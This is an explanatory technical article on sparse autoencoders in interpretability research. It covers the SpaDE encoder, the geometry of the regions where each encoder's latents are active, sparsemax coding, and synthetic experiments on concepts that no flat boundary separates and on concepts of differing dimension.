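# SpaDE and the concept geometry that sparse autoencoders assume

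## What does a sparse autoencoder assume about how concepts are arranged?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal computations of a larger one to break those computations into parts a person can understand. In *Projecting Assumptions* (NeurIPS 2025), Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues claim that each SAE design can isolate only concepts that are arranged in a particular way inside the larger network, so two designs can find different concepts in the same data. They introduced an SAE design called SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder) to illustrate this.

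The claim matters because people use SAEs to list the concepts a network represents. If an SAE's design causes it to miss whole families of concepts, a concept's absence from the list is weak evidence that the network lacks it.

### Activations, concepts and latents

When a language model processes a word, or a vision model processes a patch of a picture, each layer computes a long list of numbers called an activation. The activation is a vector $x$ with $d$ entries, or equivalently a point in $d$-dimensional space. It carries information about properties of the input, such as whether the text is in Hebrew, the word is a verb, or the picture shows a dog. These properties are the concepts that interpretability researchers want to find.

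Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) recount in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* why much of the field stopped looking for concepts in individual neurons, the hidden units of a network. Early work found neurons that matched recognizable things, but later work found many that respond to several unrelated things. A popular explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. On that view, a readable description needs more units than the network has, and researchers have to learn those units from data.

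The method for learning them is older than the problem. In 1996 the vision scientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed sparse coding to reproduce how neurons in the visual cortex respond. It describes each data point as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary:

$$\min_{D,\; z \ge 0} \; \sum_x \|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda R(z)$$

The columns of the matrix $D$ are the dictionary atoms, vectors of limited length in the same space as $x$. The code $z$ has $s$ non-negative entries, each giving the amount of one atom in the mixture. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the use of atoms, where $R(z)$ is usually the sum of the entries of $z$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. When $s$ exceeds $d$, many codes reconstruct the same $x$, and a sparse-coding algorithm has to search for a good one, which typically takes many iterations for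 every data point.

An SAE replaces that search with a single pass through one hidden layer:

$$z = g(W^\top x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b_d$$

Here $W$ is the encoder matrix, $D$ is again the dictionary, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned offsets, and $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt activation. The units of the hidden layer are called latents. Latent $i$ has an encoder vector $w_i$ (a column of $W$) and, before $g$ is applied, the value $v_i = w_i^\top x + b_i$. The function $g$ then sets most of these values to zero.

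Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept, which would give them a list of concepts without having to name any in advance. Some latents seem to do this. Hindupur and colleagues cite latents in language models that are active for the Golden Gate Bridge or for sycophantic phrases, and latents in protein models that track binding sites. If a latent faithfully represents a concept, researchers can also change its value and feed the result back into the network to steer the network's behavior.

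SAEs are still widely used in late 2026, but the reason for adopting them is disputed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report that most interpretability tools use learned features such as SAEs, directions in activation space, or models that describe activations in words, and that few use neurons. Yet in their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. Nick Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can study networks directly, without first untangling them with an SAE. Others disagree. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found across four families of open models that larger models need more neurons for each token.

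### The encoder as a projection

SAE designs in common use share the linear map $W^\top x + b_e$ and the linear decoder. They differ mainly in $g$. Hindupur and colleagues observe that $g$ is often a projection nonlinearity, meaning a step that moves a vector $v$ to the nearest point of some fixed set $S$:

$$\Pi_S\{v\} = \arg\min_{\pi \in S} \|\pi - v\|_2^2$$

The simplest case is ReLU, which replaces negative entries with zero. Its set $S$ is the non-negative orthant, which contains all vectors without a negative entry. The squared distance is a sum over entries and the constraint applies to each entry separately, so we can find the non-negative number nearest to $v_i$ for each of the $s$ entries independently. That number is $v_i$ if $v_i$ is positive and zero otherwise. For example, $(3, -1, 2, 0.5)$ becomes $(3, 0, 2, 0.5)$.

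TopK keeps the $k$ largest positive entries and sets the rest to zero. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of the same work, defines the set TopK projects onto as the non-negative vectors with at most $k$ non-zero entries. Whether an entry is kept now depends on the others. Setting a positive entry $v_i$ to zero adds $v_i^2$ to the squared distance, so the nearest point in the set drops the smallest entries. With $k = 2$ the example becomes $(3, 0, 2, 0)$, because dropping the 0.5 adds only 0.25 to the squared distance, while dropping the 2 would add 4.

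JumpReLU needs more care. It gives each latent a threshold $\theta_i$, passes $v_i$ unchanged when it exceeds the threshold, and returns zero otherwise. As a formula,

$$\text{JumpReLU}(v) = \text{ReLU}(v - \theta) + \theta \odot H(v - \theta)$$

where $H$ is the step function, one for positive entries and zero for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The step function is a projection after a shift: add one half to the input and move to whichever of 0 and 1 is nearer. JumpReLU therefore combines two projections, but it is not a projection itself. Take a threshold of 1. The possible outputs are zero and everything above 1, so a projection onto them (with the endpoint 1 included) would send an input of 0.9 to 1. JumpReLU sends it to zero.

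With this vocabulary Hindupur and colleagues write an SAE as an optimization problem on two levels:

$$\min_{D,\; z \ge 0} \; \sum_x \|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda R(z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad z = f(x) \in \arg\min_{\pi \in S} F(\pi, W, x)$$

The outer level is the sparse-coding objective again, and it learns the dictionary. The inner level is the encoder $f$. For ReLU and TopK, the inner objective $F$ is the squared distance $\|W^\top x + b_e - \pi\|_2^2$, so the inner level is exactly the projection. JumpReLU also fits if $F$ includes a penalty of $\theta_i^2$ for every non-zero entry. Keeping a positive $v_i$ then adds $\theta_i^2$ to $F$ and zeroing it adds $v_i^2$, so keeping it gives a smaller $F$ exactly when $v_i > \theta_i$.

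This formulation shows how an SAE is more restricted than sparse coding. Sparse coding allows any non-negative code for each activation, whereas an SAE allows only codes that one linear map followed by one fixed nonlinearity can produce. So even with an ideal dictionary, an SAE can miss the best sparse code, and which codes it misses depends on the encoder. The formulation adds little as a description of training, because gradient descent adjusts $W$ and $D$ together and the forward pass solves the inner problem without a separate step.

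### Where a latent is active

Hindupur and colleagues use a term from neuroscience, "receptive field", to express that restriction in terms of concepts. A latent's receptive field is the region of activation space where the latent is active, meaning its value is above zero.

In a ReLU encoder, latent $i$ is active when $w_i^\top x + b_i > 0$. The points that satisfy this inequality form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). The vector $w_i$ sets the boundary's direction and, for a given $w_i$, $b_i$ sets its distance from the origin. A JumpReLU latent is active when $w_i^\top x + b_i > \theta_i$, which also defines a half-space, but with the boundary shifted parallel to itself.

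A TopK latent has no fixed boundary of its own, since whether it is active depends on the other latents. Suppose that a particular set $M$ of $k$ latents wins the competition. Leaving aside the requirement that winning values be positive, this happens when

$$w_m^\top x \ge w_q^\top x \quad \text{for every } m \in M \text{ and } q \notin M$$

This takes $k(s-k)$ comparisons. Each one confines $x$ to a half-space whose boundary passes through the origin, and together they confine it to a pyramid with its tip at the origin. The pyramid extends forever because multiplying $x$ by a positive number changes none of the comparisons. The latent belongs to many possible winning sets, so its receptive field is the union of the pyramids for those sets. In a plane, with $k = 1$ and three latents of equal length pointing 120 degrees apart, each latent's receptive field is a 120-degree wedge.

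The derivation leaves out the encoder offset $b_e$. Many TopK SAEs instead subtract one learned vector from $x$ before encoding, which only moves the common corner to that vector. A separate offset for each latent would shift the walls by different amounts, so they might not meet at a point.

### What the authors mean by duality

Researchers want each latent to be monosemantic, meaning that it is active for only one concept. To also cover that concept, the latent needs a receptive field that contains the concept's activations and excludes those of every other concept. How the concepts must be arranged for this to be possible depends on the encoder. With ReLU or JumpReLU, the concept must be linearly separable, meaning that a single flat boundary can divide it from all the others. With TopK, each concept must occupy its own range of directions as seen from the corner.

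TopK also assumes that all concepts have about the same intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions along which a concept varies. It uses $k$ latents for every input. For any one set of $k$ latents, the reconstruction combines $k$ atoms, so it can vary along at most $k$ directions. If $k$ is 10, a concept that varies along 50 directions gets too few latents, and one that varies along a single direction gets more than it needs.

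Saying that an SAE "assumes" these things is shorthand for saying that they are the conditions under which single latents can correspond to single concepts. Training does not check whether these conditions hold.

Hindupur and colleagues call the correspondence between encoder and data a duality because a researcher can start from an encoder and work out which arrangement of concepts it suits, or start from a known arrangement and design an encoder to fit it. They did the latter with SpaDE, which measures how far an activation lies from a set of learned points. They don't mean duality in the sense used in optimization theory, where each minimization problem has a partner problem that bounds it. They derive the receptive fields exactly, but they label the theorem that links these fields to data informal, and it depends on requiring latents to be monosemantic.

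### Two ways for concepts to break the pattern

Whether this matters depends on how real networks arrange their concepts, which nobody fully knows. Hindupur and colleagues pick out two properties that earlier work gives some evidence for.

A concept is nonlinearly separable when no single flat boundary divides it from all the others. For example, if a cluster of points is surrounded by other clusters, any half-space that contains the middle cluster also includes at least one of its neighbors. As evidence that networks represent concepts in something like this way, the paper cites the "onion" features that Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) reported in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained gated recurrent networks, an older architecture that reads a sequence one token at a time, to repeat sequences of up to nine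 random tokens. The smallest networks stored the token at each position at a different scale of magnitude, like the layers of an onion, so any direction cuts across several layers. Replacing a token by editing the matching layer worked 83% of the time in networks with 48 hidden units and 87% of the time in networks with 64. Edits that relied on finding a separate linear subspace for each position worked 0% of the time.

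This is good evidence that such representations can exist, but weaker evidence that they are common in the models people now interpret. The same edits to linear subspaces succeeded 91% of the time with 512 hidden units and 100% with 1,024, so networks with more capacity than they need seem more likely to learn the linear solution.

The paper also uses the example of days of the week, which some language models place around a circle. The example doesn't fit individual days well, because each of seven evenly spaced points on a circle is linearly separable from the other six. On a circle of radius 1, Monday sits at 1 along the direction that points at it, and its nearest neighbors sit at about 0.62, so a flat boundary at 0.8 isolates Monday if the clusters are tight. The example works if the concept is "day of the week" as a whole, because any half-space that contains the entire circle also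 contains everything inside it.

The circle better illustrates the other property, heterogeneity, which means that different concepts have different intrinsic dimensions. Days of the week need two dimensions. The evidence that Hindupur and colleagues cite suggests that truth needs only one, a direction along which true statements differ from false ones. They also mention refusal in language models, which seems to involve several axes, including role-playing and hypothetical narrative.

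The paper judges the three common designs against both properties:

| Encoder | Receptive field of a latent | Arrangement it suits | Copes with nonlinear separability? | Copes with heterogeneity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Half-space | Linearly separable concepts | No | Yes |
| JumpReLU | Half-space | Linearly separable concepts | No | Yes |
| TopK | Union of pyramids with a common corner | Concepts separable by angle, all of the same dimension | To some extent | No |

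ReLU and JumpReLU can handle heterogeneity because they don't fix the number of active latents, so more can be active for a complicated concept than for a simple one. TopK partly handles separability because competition between latents allows the region where a latent is active to take more varied shapes than a half-space. But TopK can't separate onion features, which differ only in magnitude. Two such concepts lie on the same ray from the corner, and therefore in the same pyramids, so any TopK latent that is active for one is also active for the other.

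### How much follows from the argument

The weak point in this argument is the requirement that a single latent match the concept. In the earlier example of a cluster in a plane with neighbors all around it, three half-planes can each contain the cluster while excluding a different part of its surroundings, and their overlap is a triangle around the cluster. None of the three latents is monosemantic, but the concept is present exactly when all three are active. In $d$ dimensions, $d + 1$ half-spaces are enough to enclose a bounded region. A ReLU SAE can therefore carry full information about a concept that no single latent isolates.

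The geometry therefore limits what a person can read from one latent at a time, which is a narrower result than some of the authors' phrasing suggests. The paper's abstract concludes that an SAE "determines what can be seen at all", and the shorter account says that a latent will never activate for a concept outside the bounds of its design. With half-spaces, the usual error is instead that the latent activates for several other concepts as well as the intended one.

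The narrower result still matters in practice because SAEs are attractive for letting a researcher label latents one by one. That advantage shrinks quickly if meaning depends on combinations of latents, since an SAE with 16,000 latents has about 128 million pairs. Training also does not obviously favor useful combinations, because the objective rewards low error and few active latents, and a triangle of three latents around one cluster is an inefficient way to get both.

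It is unclear how often concepts in a large network fail to be linearly separable. Two-dimensional pictures may make the problem look more common than it is, because clusters crowd each other more easily in a plane than in a space with thousands of dimensions. Any $d + 1$ points in general position in $d$ dimensions are the corners of a simplex, and a flat boundary can separate each corner from the rest. This applies only to the centers of clusters, though, and wide clusters can still overlap along every direction. Hindupur and colleagues concentrate on mutually exclusive concepts, where the presence of one rules out the others. Separate clusters are a less natural picture for concepts that can occur together, as when a sentence is in Hebrew and about a bridge. The authors hold that their argument about assumptions still applies when concepts overlap, though the expected pattern of latents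 active together would change.

They compare their result with an earlier one about disentanglement, the attempt to recover the independent factors behind a dataset (the shape, color and position of an object, say) without labels. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible in general. Any set of two or more independent factors can be scrambled in infinitely many ways that make every new factor depend on every old one but leave the data looking exactly the same. For example, a round cloud of points looks the same after a 45-degree rotation, so no algorithm can recover the original axes from the cloud alone. A method can succeed only if it has built-in preferences that match the structure of the data. Locatello and colleagues add that the task may still be possible in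 practice, because real data may have structure that a well-chosen method can exploit.

Both results show that a method without labels finds what its design favors. The disentanglement theorem covers every unsupervised method and shows that the data alone cannot determine which representation is correct. Hindupur and colleagues prove nothing that general, but they work out the specific shapes that three popular encoders impose. They also suggest that SAE research adopt weak supervision, as disentanglement research did, for instance by using correlations between neighboring tokens as extra information about which concepts belong together.

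## How does SpaDE turn an activation into a sparse code?

SpaDE learns one point in activation space for each latent, called the latent's prototype. It gives the largest values to the latents whose prototypes lie nearest to the activation. If $w_i$ is the prototype of latent $i$, the code is

$$z = \text{Sparsemax}(v), \qquad v_i = -\lambda \|x - w_i\|_2^2$$

Here $\lambda$ is a positive scale factor applied to the distances. (In the sparse-coding formula, the same letter was the weight of the sparsity penalty. From here on that weight is $\gamma$.)

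Sparsemax is a projection nonlinearity whose set $S$ is the probability simplex, which contains all vectors with non-negative entries that sum to one. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) proposed it as an alternative to softmax, the standard way to turn a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. Unlike softmax, sparsemax can set entries to exactly zero.

Hindupur and colleagues chose these parts to handle nonlinear separability and heterogeneity, two properties that common designs handle badly. The entries must sum to one, so the value of each latent depends on the scores of all the others. This dependence allows receptive fields that are not half-spaces, which helps with nonlinear separability. The simplex helps with heterogeneity because it doesn't fix the number of active latents: a corner has one non-zero entry, a point on an edge has two, and a point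 inside a triangular face has three. The authors use distances because a linear map responds mostly to an activation's direction, and they wanted receptive fields that also depend on its magnitude.

### Computing the code

The nearest point on the simplex has a simple form. Sparsemax subtracts one threshold $\tau$ from every score and replaces negative results with zero, so $z_i = \max(v_i - \tau, 0)$. The only work is to find the $\tau$ that makes the entries sum to one:

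1. Sort the scores from largest to smallest, $v_{(1)} \ge v_{(2)} \ge \dots \ge v_{(s)}$.
2. Find the largest $k$ for which $1 + k\,v_{(k)} > v_{(1)} + \dots + v_{(k)}$. The top $k$ latents are the active ones.
3. Set $\tau = (v_{(1)} + \dots + v_{(k)} - 1)/k$.

Take three latents with prototypes $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$, and the activation $x = (0.4, 0)$.

| Prototype | Squared distance from $x$ | Code at $\lambda = 1$ | Code at $\lambda = 10$ |
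|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | 0.16 | 0.6 | 1 |
| $(1,0)$ | 0.36 | 0.4 | 0 |
| $(0,2)$ | 4.16 | 0 | 0 |

At $\lambda = 1$ the scores are $-0.16$, $-0.36$ and $-4.16$. The test in step 2 holds for $k = 2$, since $1 - 0.72 = 0.28$ is more than $-0.52$, and it fails for $k = 3$. The threshold is $(-0.52 - 1)/2 = -0.76$, which gives the code $(0.6, 0.4, 0)$. If the dictionary atoms equal the prototypes, the reconstruction is $0.6\,(0,0) + 0.4\,(1,0) = (0.4, 0)$, which equals $x$. At $\lambda = 10$ the scores are ten times as far apart, so only the first latent is active. The reconstruction is then $(0,0)$, with a squared error of 0.16.

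There is an easier way to see which latents are active. The scores above $\tau$ exceed it by a total of one, so latent $i$ is active exactly when the scores above $v_i$ exceed it by a total of less than one. In terms of distances, the condition is

$$\sum_j \max\left(\|x - w_i\|_2^2 - \|x - w_j\|_2^2,\; 0\right) < \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

If a prototype is closer to $x$ than $w_i$ is, the difference between their squared distances from $x$ counts towards a total. Latent $i$ is active if that total is below $1/\lambda$. In the example, only one prototype is closer to $x$ than $(1,0)$ is, by 0.20 in squared distance, so the second latent is active for any $\lambda$ below 5.

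The exact reconstruction at $\lambda = 1$ depends on the spacing of the prototypes. Between two prototypes a distance $L$ apart, the code matches the position of $x$ only if $\lambda L^2 = 1$. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the code becomes $(0.55, 0.45, 0)$ and the reconstruction moves to $(0.45, 0)$. The decoder can correct this shift because SpaDE learns its atoms separately from its prototypes. Atoms at $(-0.5, 0)$ and $(1.5, 0)$ would restore $x$. A decoder can't correct the error at $\lambda = 10$ this way, because most points between the two prototypes get one of only two codes.

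### What does measuring distance add?

SpaDE looks quadratic in $x$, but it isn't. Expanding the square gives

$$v_i = 2\lambda\, w_i^\top x \;-\; \lambda \|w_i\|_2^2 \;-\; \lambda \|x\|_2^2$$

The last term is the same for every latent. Martins and Astudillo show that adding a constant to every score leaves the output of sparsemax unchanged, since the threshold moves by the same amount. The term therefore drops out:

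$$z = \text{Sparsemax}(2\lambda W^\top x + b), \qquad b_i = -\lambda \|w_i\|_2^2$$

This is an ordinary linear encoder followed by sparsemax, with a bias that the prototype determines. For a given set $M$ of active latents, writing out the threshold gives the exact formula

$$z_i = \text{ReLU}\left(2\lambda\,(w_i - \bar{w})^\top x - \lambda\Big(\|w_i\|_2^2 - \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{j \in M}\|w_j\|_2^2\Big) + \frac{1}{|M|}\right)$$

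where $\bar{w}$ is the mean of the active prototypes. In the example, the first latent gets $-0.4 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.6$, as before. The printed versions in the paper contain two slips: this formula appears without the sum over $\|w_j\|^2$, and the matching formula for the receptive field lacks the factor of 2 on the linear term. Without that factor the example's code would be $(0.8, 0.2, 0)$. Neither slip affects the argument. SpaDE is piecewise linear and continuous, and within each piece it acts like a ReLU encoder whose origin has moved to suit the active latents.

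Using distances restricts the codes SpaDE's encoder can produce. A linear encoder with freely learned biases, followed by sparsemax, can produce all of those codes and others. One clear benefit of the restriction is that latent $i$ must be active when $x$ equals $w_i$, because no prototype is closer. With free biases, a latent could have a bias so low that it is never active. Sensitivity to magnitude doesn't require distances, because separate biases are enough to distinguish two points on the same ray from the origin.

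Hindupur and colleagues compare SpaDE with ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK, but not with a linear encoder followed by sparsemax. We therefore can't tell from their experiments how much of SpaDE's behavior comes from distance and how much from sparsemax. Distance matters more in the training loss.

### The shape of a receptive field

Points that activate exactly the same set of latents form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides and no dents. The paper describes a latent's receptive field as the union of the polytopes whose active set includes that latent. It calls these fields local and flexible because each lies around its latent's prototype and has boundaries that depend on where the other prototypes are.

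The union is in fact a single convex region. In the condition for a latent to be active, each difference of squared distances is linear in $x$ because $\|x\|^2$ cancels. A sum of terms of the form $\max(\text{linear}, 0)$ is a convex function, and the points where a convex function stays below a fixed value form a convex set. As $\lambda$ grows, the region where the latent is active shrinks to the set of points closer to $w_i$ than to any other prototype.

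One SpaDE latent can thus isolate a cluster with neighbors on every side, which a half-space can't do. But it can't isolate a concept that surrounds another one, such as a ring with a cluster in the middle, because any convex region that contains the ring also contains the cluster. SpaDE would need several latents for the ring, each covering one part of it.

The receptive fields are also "local" only in a qualified sense, because a field is bounded only if other prototypes surround its own. With two prototypes, each field is a half-space, and an activation a million units away can still produce a value of 1. In a space with thousands of dimensions, it takes a very large number of points to surround one point, so most fields in a realistic dictionary are probably unbounded. This does little harm where there are no data, but a SpaDE latent's value doesn't indicate when an activation is unlike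 anything in training.

### Training

SpaDE learns its prototypes, atoms and $\lambda$ together by gradient descent on

$$\sum_x \left( \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \gamma \sum_i z_i \|x - w_i\|_2^2 \right)$$

The usual sparsity penalty, the sum of the entries of $z$, would have no effect here because that sum is always one. SpaDE instead uses a penalty from *K-Deep Simplex* (Tasissa, Tankala and colleagues, 2023), a dictionary-learning method that represents each data point as a weighted average of nearby learned landmarks. K-Deep Simplex finds its codes iteratively, whereas SpaDE computes them in one pass. The theoretical analysis of K-Deep Simplex assumes that the data come from a Delaunay triangulation, which divides space into simplices with landmarks at their corners.

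In the example, the code $(0.6, 0.4, 0)$ has a penalty of $0.6 \times 0.16 + 0.4 \times 0.36 = 0.24$. The sparser code $(1, 0, 0)$ has a lower penalty, 0.16, but a higher reconstruction error. If the atoms equal the prototypes, the two-latent code has the lower total loss as long as $\gamma$ is below 2.

An identity makes the effect of the penalty clearer. If $\tilde{w} = \sum_i z_i w_i$ is the weighted average of the prototypes, then

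$$\sum_i z_i \|x - w_i\|_2^2 = \|x - \tilde{w}\|_2^2 + \sum_i z_i \|w_i - \tilde{w}\|_2^2$$

The first term is the error from rebuilding $x$ with the prototypes, and the second is the spread of the active prototypes. The terms are $0$ and $0.24$ for the first code above, and $0.16$ and $0$ for the second. The penalty pulls prototypes toward the data and discourages combinations of distant ones. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that this keeps dictionary atoms close to the data, which might make SAEs more stable from one training run to the next. But the penalty doesn't include the atoms, which start at the same positions as the prototypes and can then move away.

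The scale $\lambda$ starts at one divided by twice the number of input dimensions, and a softplus function keeps it positive. A larger $\lambda$ gives sparser codes, so training adjusts the sparsity level, which also depends on the choice of $\gamma$. SpaDE has no pre-encoder bias, the learned vector that many SAEs subtract from $x$ before encoding. It would be redundant, because subtracting a vector from $x$ has the same effect as adding that vector to every prototype.

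If $k$ latents are active for an input, a small increase $\delta$ in the score of one of them raises its value by $(1 - 1/k)\,\delta$ and lowers the value of each of the other active latents by $\delta/k$. An inactive latent gets no gradient from that input, through either the reconstruction or the penalty, so a prototype that starts far from all the data may stay unused.

The encoder also has an interpretation in terms of optimal transport, the theory of moving mass at the lowest cost. If $d_i$ is the squared distance from $x$ to prototype $i$, the code minimizes

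$$d^\top \pi + \frac{\pi^\top \pi}{2\lambda}$$

over the simplex. We can think of $x$ as one unit of mass to be shipped to the prototypes. The first term is the shipping cost, and the second is lower when the mass is spread over more prototypes. The problem is one-sided because nothing fixes how much mass each prototype receives over the whole dataset, so nothing forces all of them into use. The reconstruction error doesn't appear in this objective at all, which is why the encoder rebuilds $x$ well only if training has put the prototypes and atoms in suitable places.

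### Codes that sum to one

Since the entries of $z$ sum to one, every reconstruction is a weighted average of atoms, plus the decoder bias if there is one. It always lies in the convex hull of the atoms, the smallest convex region that contains them all, shifted by any bias. The atoms have no length limit, so training can spread them out until the hull covers the data.

SpaDE's latent values have a fixed sum, so they can't all shrink at once. This is an advantage over ReLU SAEs, where the usual penalty makes latent values too small for good reconstruction, an effect called shrinkage. The SpaDE paper also cites a result on word embeddings in which representations are weighted averages of concept vectors, as in SpaDE.

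The drawback is that a latent's value measures its share of a fixed total rather than how strongly a concept is present, so the same concept at the same strength can get a lower value when another prototype is also close to the activation. At least one latent is always active, even when the activation matches none of the prototypes.

A more serious problem arises when concepts occur together. Suppose ten concepts are independently on or off, and each one, when on, adds its own unit vector to the activation, with all ten vectors orthogonal. A ReLU SAE can represent these activations with ten latents, one per concept. If SpaDE instead has a prototype and an atom at each of the 1,024 possible combinations, and $\lambda$ is at least 1, only the matching latent is active. The reconstruction error and the penalty are then both zero, so the loss is as low as possible even though no latent stands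 for a single concept.

Hindupur and colleagues prove a theorem that seems to answer this objection. If data come from ordinary sparse coding, then after rescaling, codes on the simplex can also represent them, with at most one extra atom. The proof shrinks the data until no code sums to more than one, then adds an atom at zero that gets the remaining weight. The proof needs the original codes to be non-negative, although the theorem doesn't include this condition. In our example, we can stretch the atoms instead of shrinking the data. Ten atoms of length 10 and one at zero are enough, and each concept that is on gets a value of 0.1.

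The theorem shows that this code exists, but not that SpaDE's encoder can produce it or that training would find it. In this example, the encoder can produce it exactly. At $\lambda = 1$, the prototype of the zero atom must be at about 0.88 along each of the ten directions, and each of the others at about 0.93 along every direction plus another 0.05 along its own. All eleven prototypes are then near the point where every concept is on, far from most activations. If every combination is equally common, the penalty averages about 4.1 per input, compared with zero when each of the 1,024 combinations has its own prototype. Any positive $\gamma$ therefore favors one latent per combination, provided the dictionary is large enough. A smaller dictionary requires a compromise, which the theory doesn't specify.

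The SpaDE paper lists among the method's limitations that it assumes concepts are separated by Euclidean distance, and that its latents can become too specialized when codes are very sparse. The following example suggests that both problems come largely from the penalty. Suppose a concept depends on one weak direction, while the activations vary widely along others. Two prototypes that differ only along the weak direction can separate activations with the concept from those without it, because variation along the other directions affects both distances equally and cancels in the encoder. That variation doesn't cancel in the penalty, which is lower when the prototypes follow it.

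### Two other ways to change the encoder

Two designs from 2026 also depart from the usual encoder. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps sparsemax but replaces distance with attention, the mechanism transformers use to decide how much weight to give each item in a list. The activation is the query. The encoder and decoder share one set of learned concept vectors, which serve as both the keys that determine the scores and the values that form the reconstruction. Training uses the reconstruction error alone. The scores have no bias, so at the origin they are all zero and every latent is active, which SpaDE avoids by including a bias.

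Wang and colleagues cite the SpaDE paper but don't include SpaDE among their baselines. One of their comparisons nevertheless bears on the question of distance. They rebuilt the activations of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, from only the ten latents most often active for each class, and then measured how well CLIP classified ImageNet pictures:

| Encoder | Accuracy with ten latents per class |
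|---|---|
| Standard encoder with ReLU | 22.2% |
| Attention with ReLU | 24.1% |
| Standard encoder with sparsemax | 39.7% |
| Attention with sparsemax | 42.1% |

Most of the gain came from sparsemax, without measuring distance. This is only suggestive evidence about SpaDE, because the ReLU encoders used a preset penalty and the comparison did not match sparsity levels. Still, it makes the missing comparison between SpaDE and a linear encoder with sparsemax seem more important.

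Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, address a different restriction, the single pass. Their encoder starts from $z^{(0)} = 0$ and repeats

$$z^{(t)} = \text{AbsTopK}_k\left(A z^{(t-1)} + W(x - b)\right)$$

five times. AbsTopK keeps the $k$ entries with the largest absolute values, including negative ones. The learned matrix $A$ allows the latents chosen in one step to raise or lower the scores of others in the next, so the encoder can revise its first choice, as a sparse-coding algorithm does. Training takes about 10–15% longer than for a standard TopK SAE.

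On synthetic data built from 4,096 independent random atoms, the extra steps cut the mean squared error from 0.318 to 0.001. The overlap between the sets of latents active in two separate training runs (shared latents divided by all latents active in either run) rose from 0.49 to 0.997. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the error fell from 0.179 to 0.148, but the overlap also fell, from 0.53 to 0.38. Both also fell on the vision model DINOv2. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem lies in optimization, since the encoder is expressive enough to reduce the error. They compare their encoder with variants of TopK but not with SpaDE, so nobody has yet shown whether SpaDE's restrictions make its codes more repeatable on real activations.

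## What did the synthetic experiments show?

Hindupur and colleagues first tested their argument on artificial data, where each concept is a cluster of points and they knew which cluster each point belonged to. One dataset contains clusters that are not linearly separable, and the other contains clusters with different intrinsic dimensions. They trained ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and SpaDE SAEs on the unlabeled points at a range of sparsity levels.

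### Scoring a latent

To measure how well a latent matches a concept, Hindupur and colleagues treated the latent as a detector that is active on a point when its value exceeds $10^{-6}$. Precision is the share of the points activating the latent that belong to the concept. Recall is the share of the concept's points that activate the latent. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

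With six clusters of equal size, some simple cases give these scores:

| The latent is active on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target cluster only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The target and one other cluster | 1/2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| The target and two other clusters | 1/3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| All six clusters | 1/6 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Half of the target, nothing else | 1 | 1/2 | 0.67 |

A latent that covers half of one cluster gets the same score as a latent that covers two whole clusters, although only the first is monosemantic. The score also doesn't depend on how far a latent's value rises above the cut-off.

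### Clusters that no flat boundary isolates

The first dataset has six round Gaussian clusters in a plane, spaced 60 degrees apart around the origin. Their centers alternate between distances of 1 and 3 from the origin. Each cluster has a million points and a variance of $2^{-5.5}$, or a standard deviation of about 0.15. The SAEs had 128 latents.

The inner cluster centered at $(1, 0)$ is not linearly separable from the outer clusters. The three outer centers, at $(1.5, 2.6)$, $(1.5, -2.6)$ and $(-3, 0)$, form a triangle. Its edge nearest to the inner center lies on the line $x = 1.5$, so the inner center is inside the triangle. A half-plane that excludes all three corners of a triangle also excludes everything inside it, so any half-plane that contains the inner center also contains at least one outer center. Each outer cluster is linearly separable, because a line 1.75 from the origin can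 separate it from the other clusters.

The paper reports F1 scores for one outer and one inner cluster. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached 1.0 on the outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on the inner one. SpaDE's best latent scored 1.0 on both. TopK did only moderately well, with similar scores on the two clusters, although its best latent captured the outer cluster well.

A half-plane can pick out the inner cluster with a higher F1 than the 0.5 these SAEs reached. Their score matches a half-plane that faces the inner cluster directly, such as $x > 0.25$, which contains that cluster and its two outer neighbors and so has a precision of 1/3. If we tilt the boundary by 30 degrees and place it 0.43 from the origin, the half-plane contains the inner cluster and only one outer neighbor. The centers of the inner cluster and of the nearest excluded clusters are all about 2.9 standard deviations from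 this boundary, so few points fall on the wrong side, and the F1 is about 0.67.

Hindupur and colleagues don't explain why training stopped at 0.5. The relevant boundaries may have stayed close to the origin. A half-plane through the origin contains about half of this dataset whichever way it faces, so it can't score much above 0.5 on any cluster. But the same SAEs must have learned boundaries away from the origin to isolate the outer cluster.

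The tilted latent also shows how much information is lost by counting a latent only as active or inactive. If its encoder vector has length 1, its value averages about 0.43 on the inner cluster and 2.2 on the outer one. Classifying points with values between 0 and 1.3 as the inner cluster would give an F1 above 0.99. So one ReLU latent can carry almost all the information about a concept that isn't linearly separable, but a label based on when the latent is active would miss that information.

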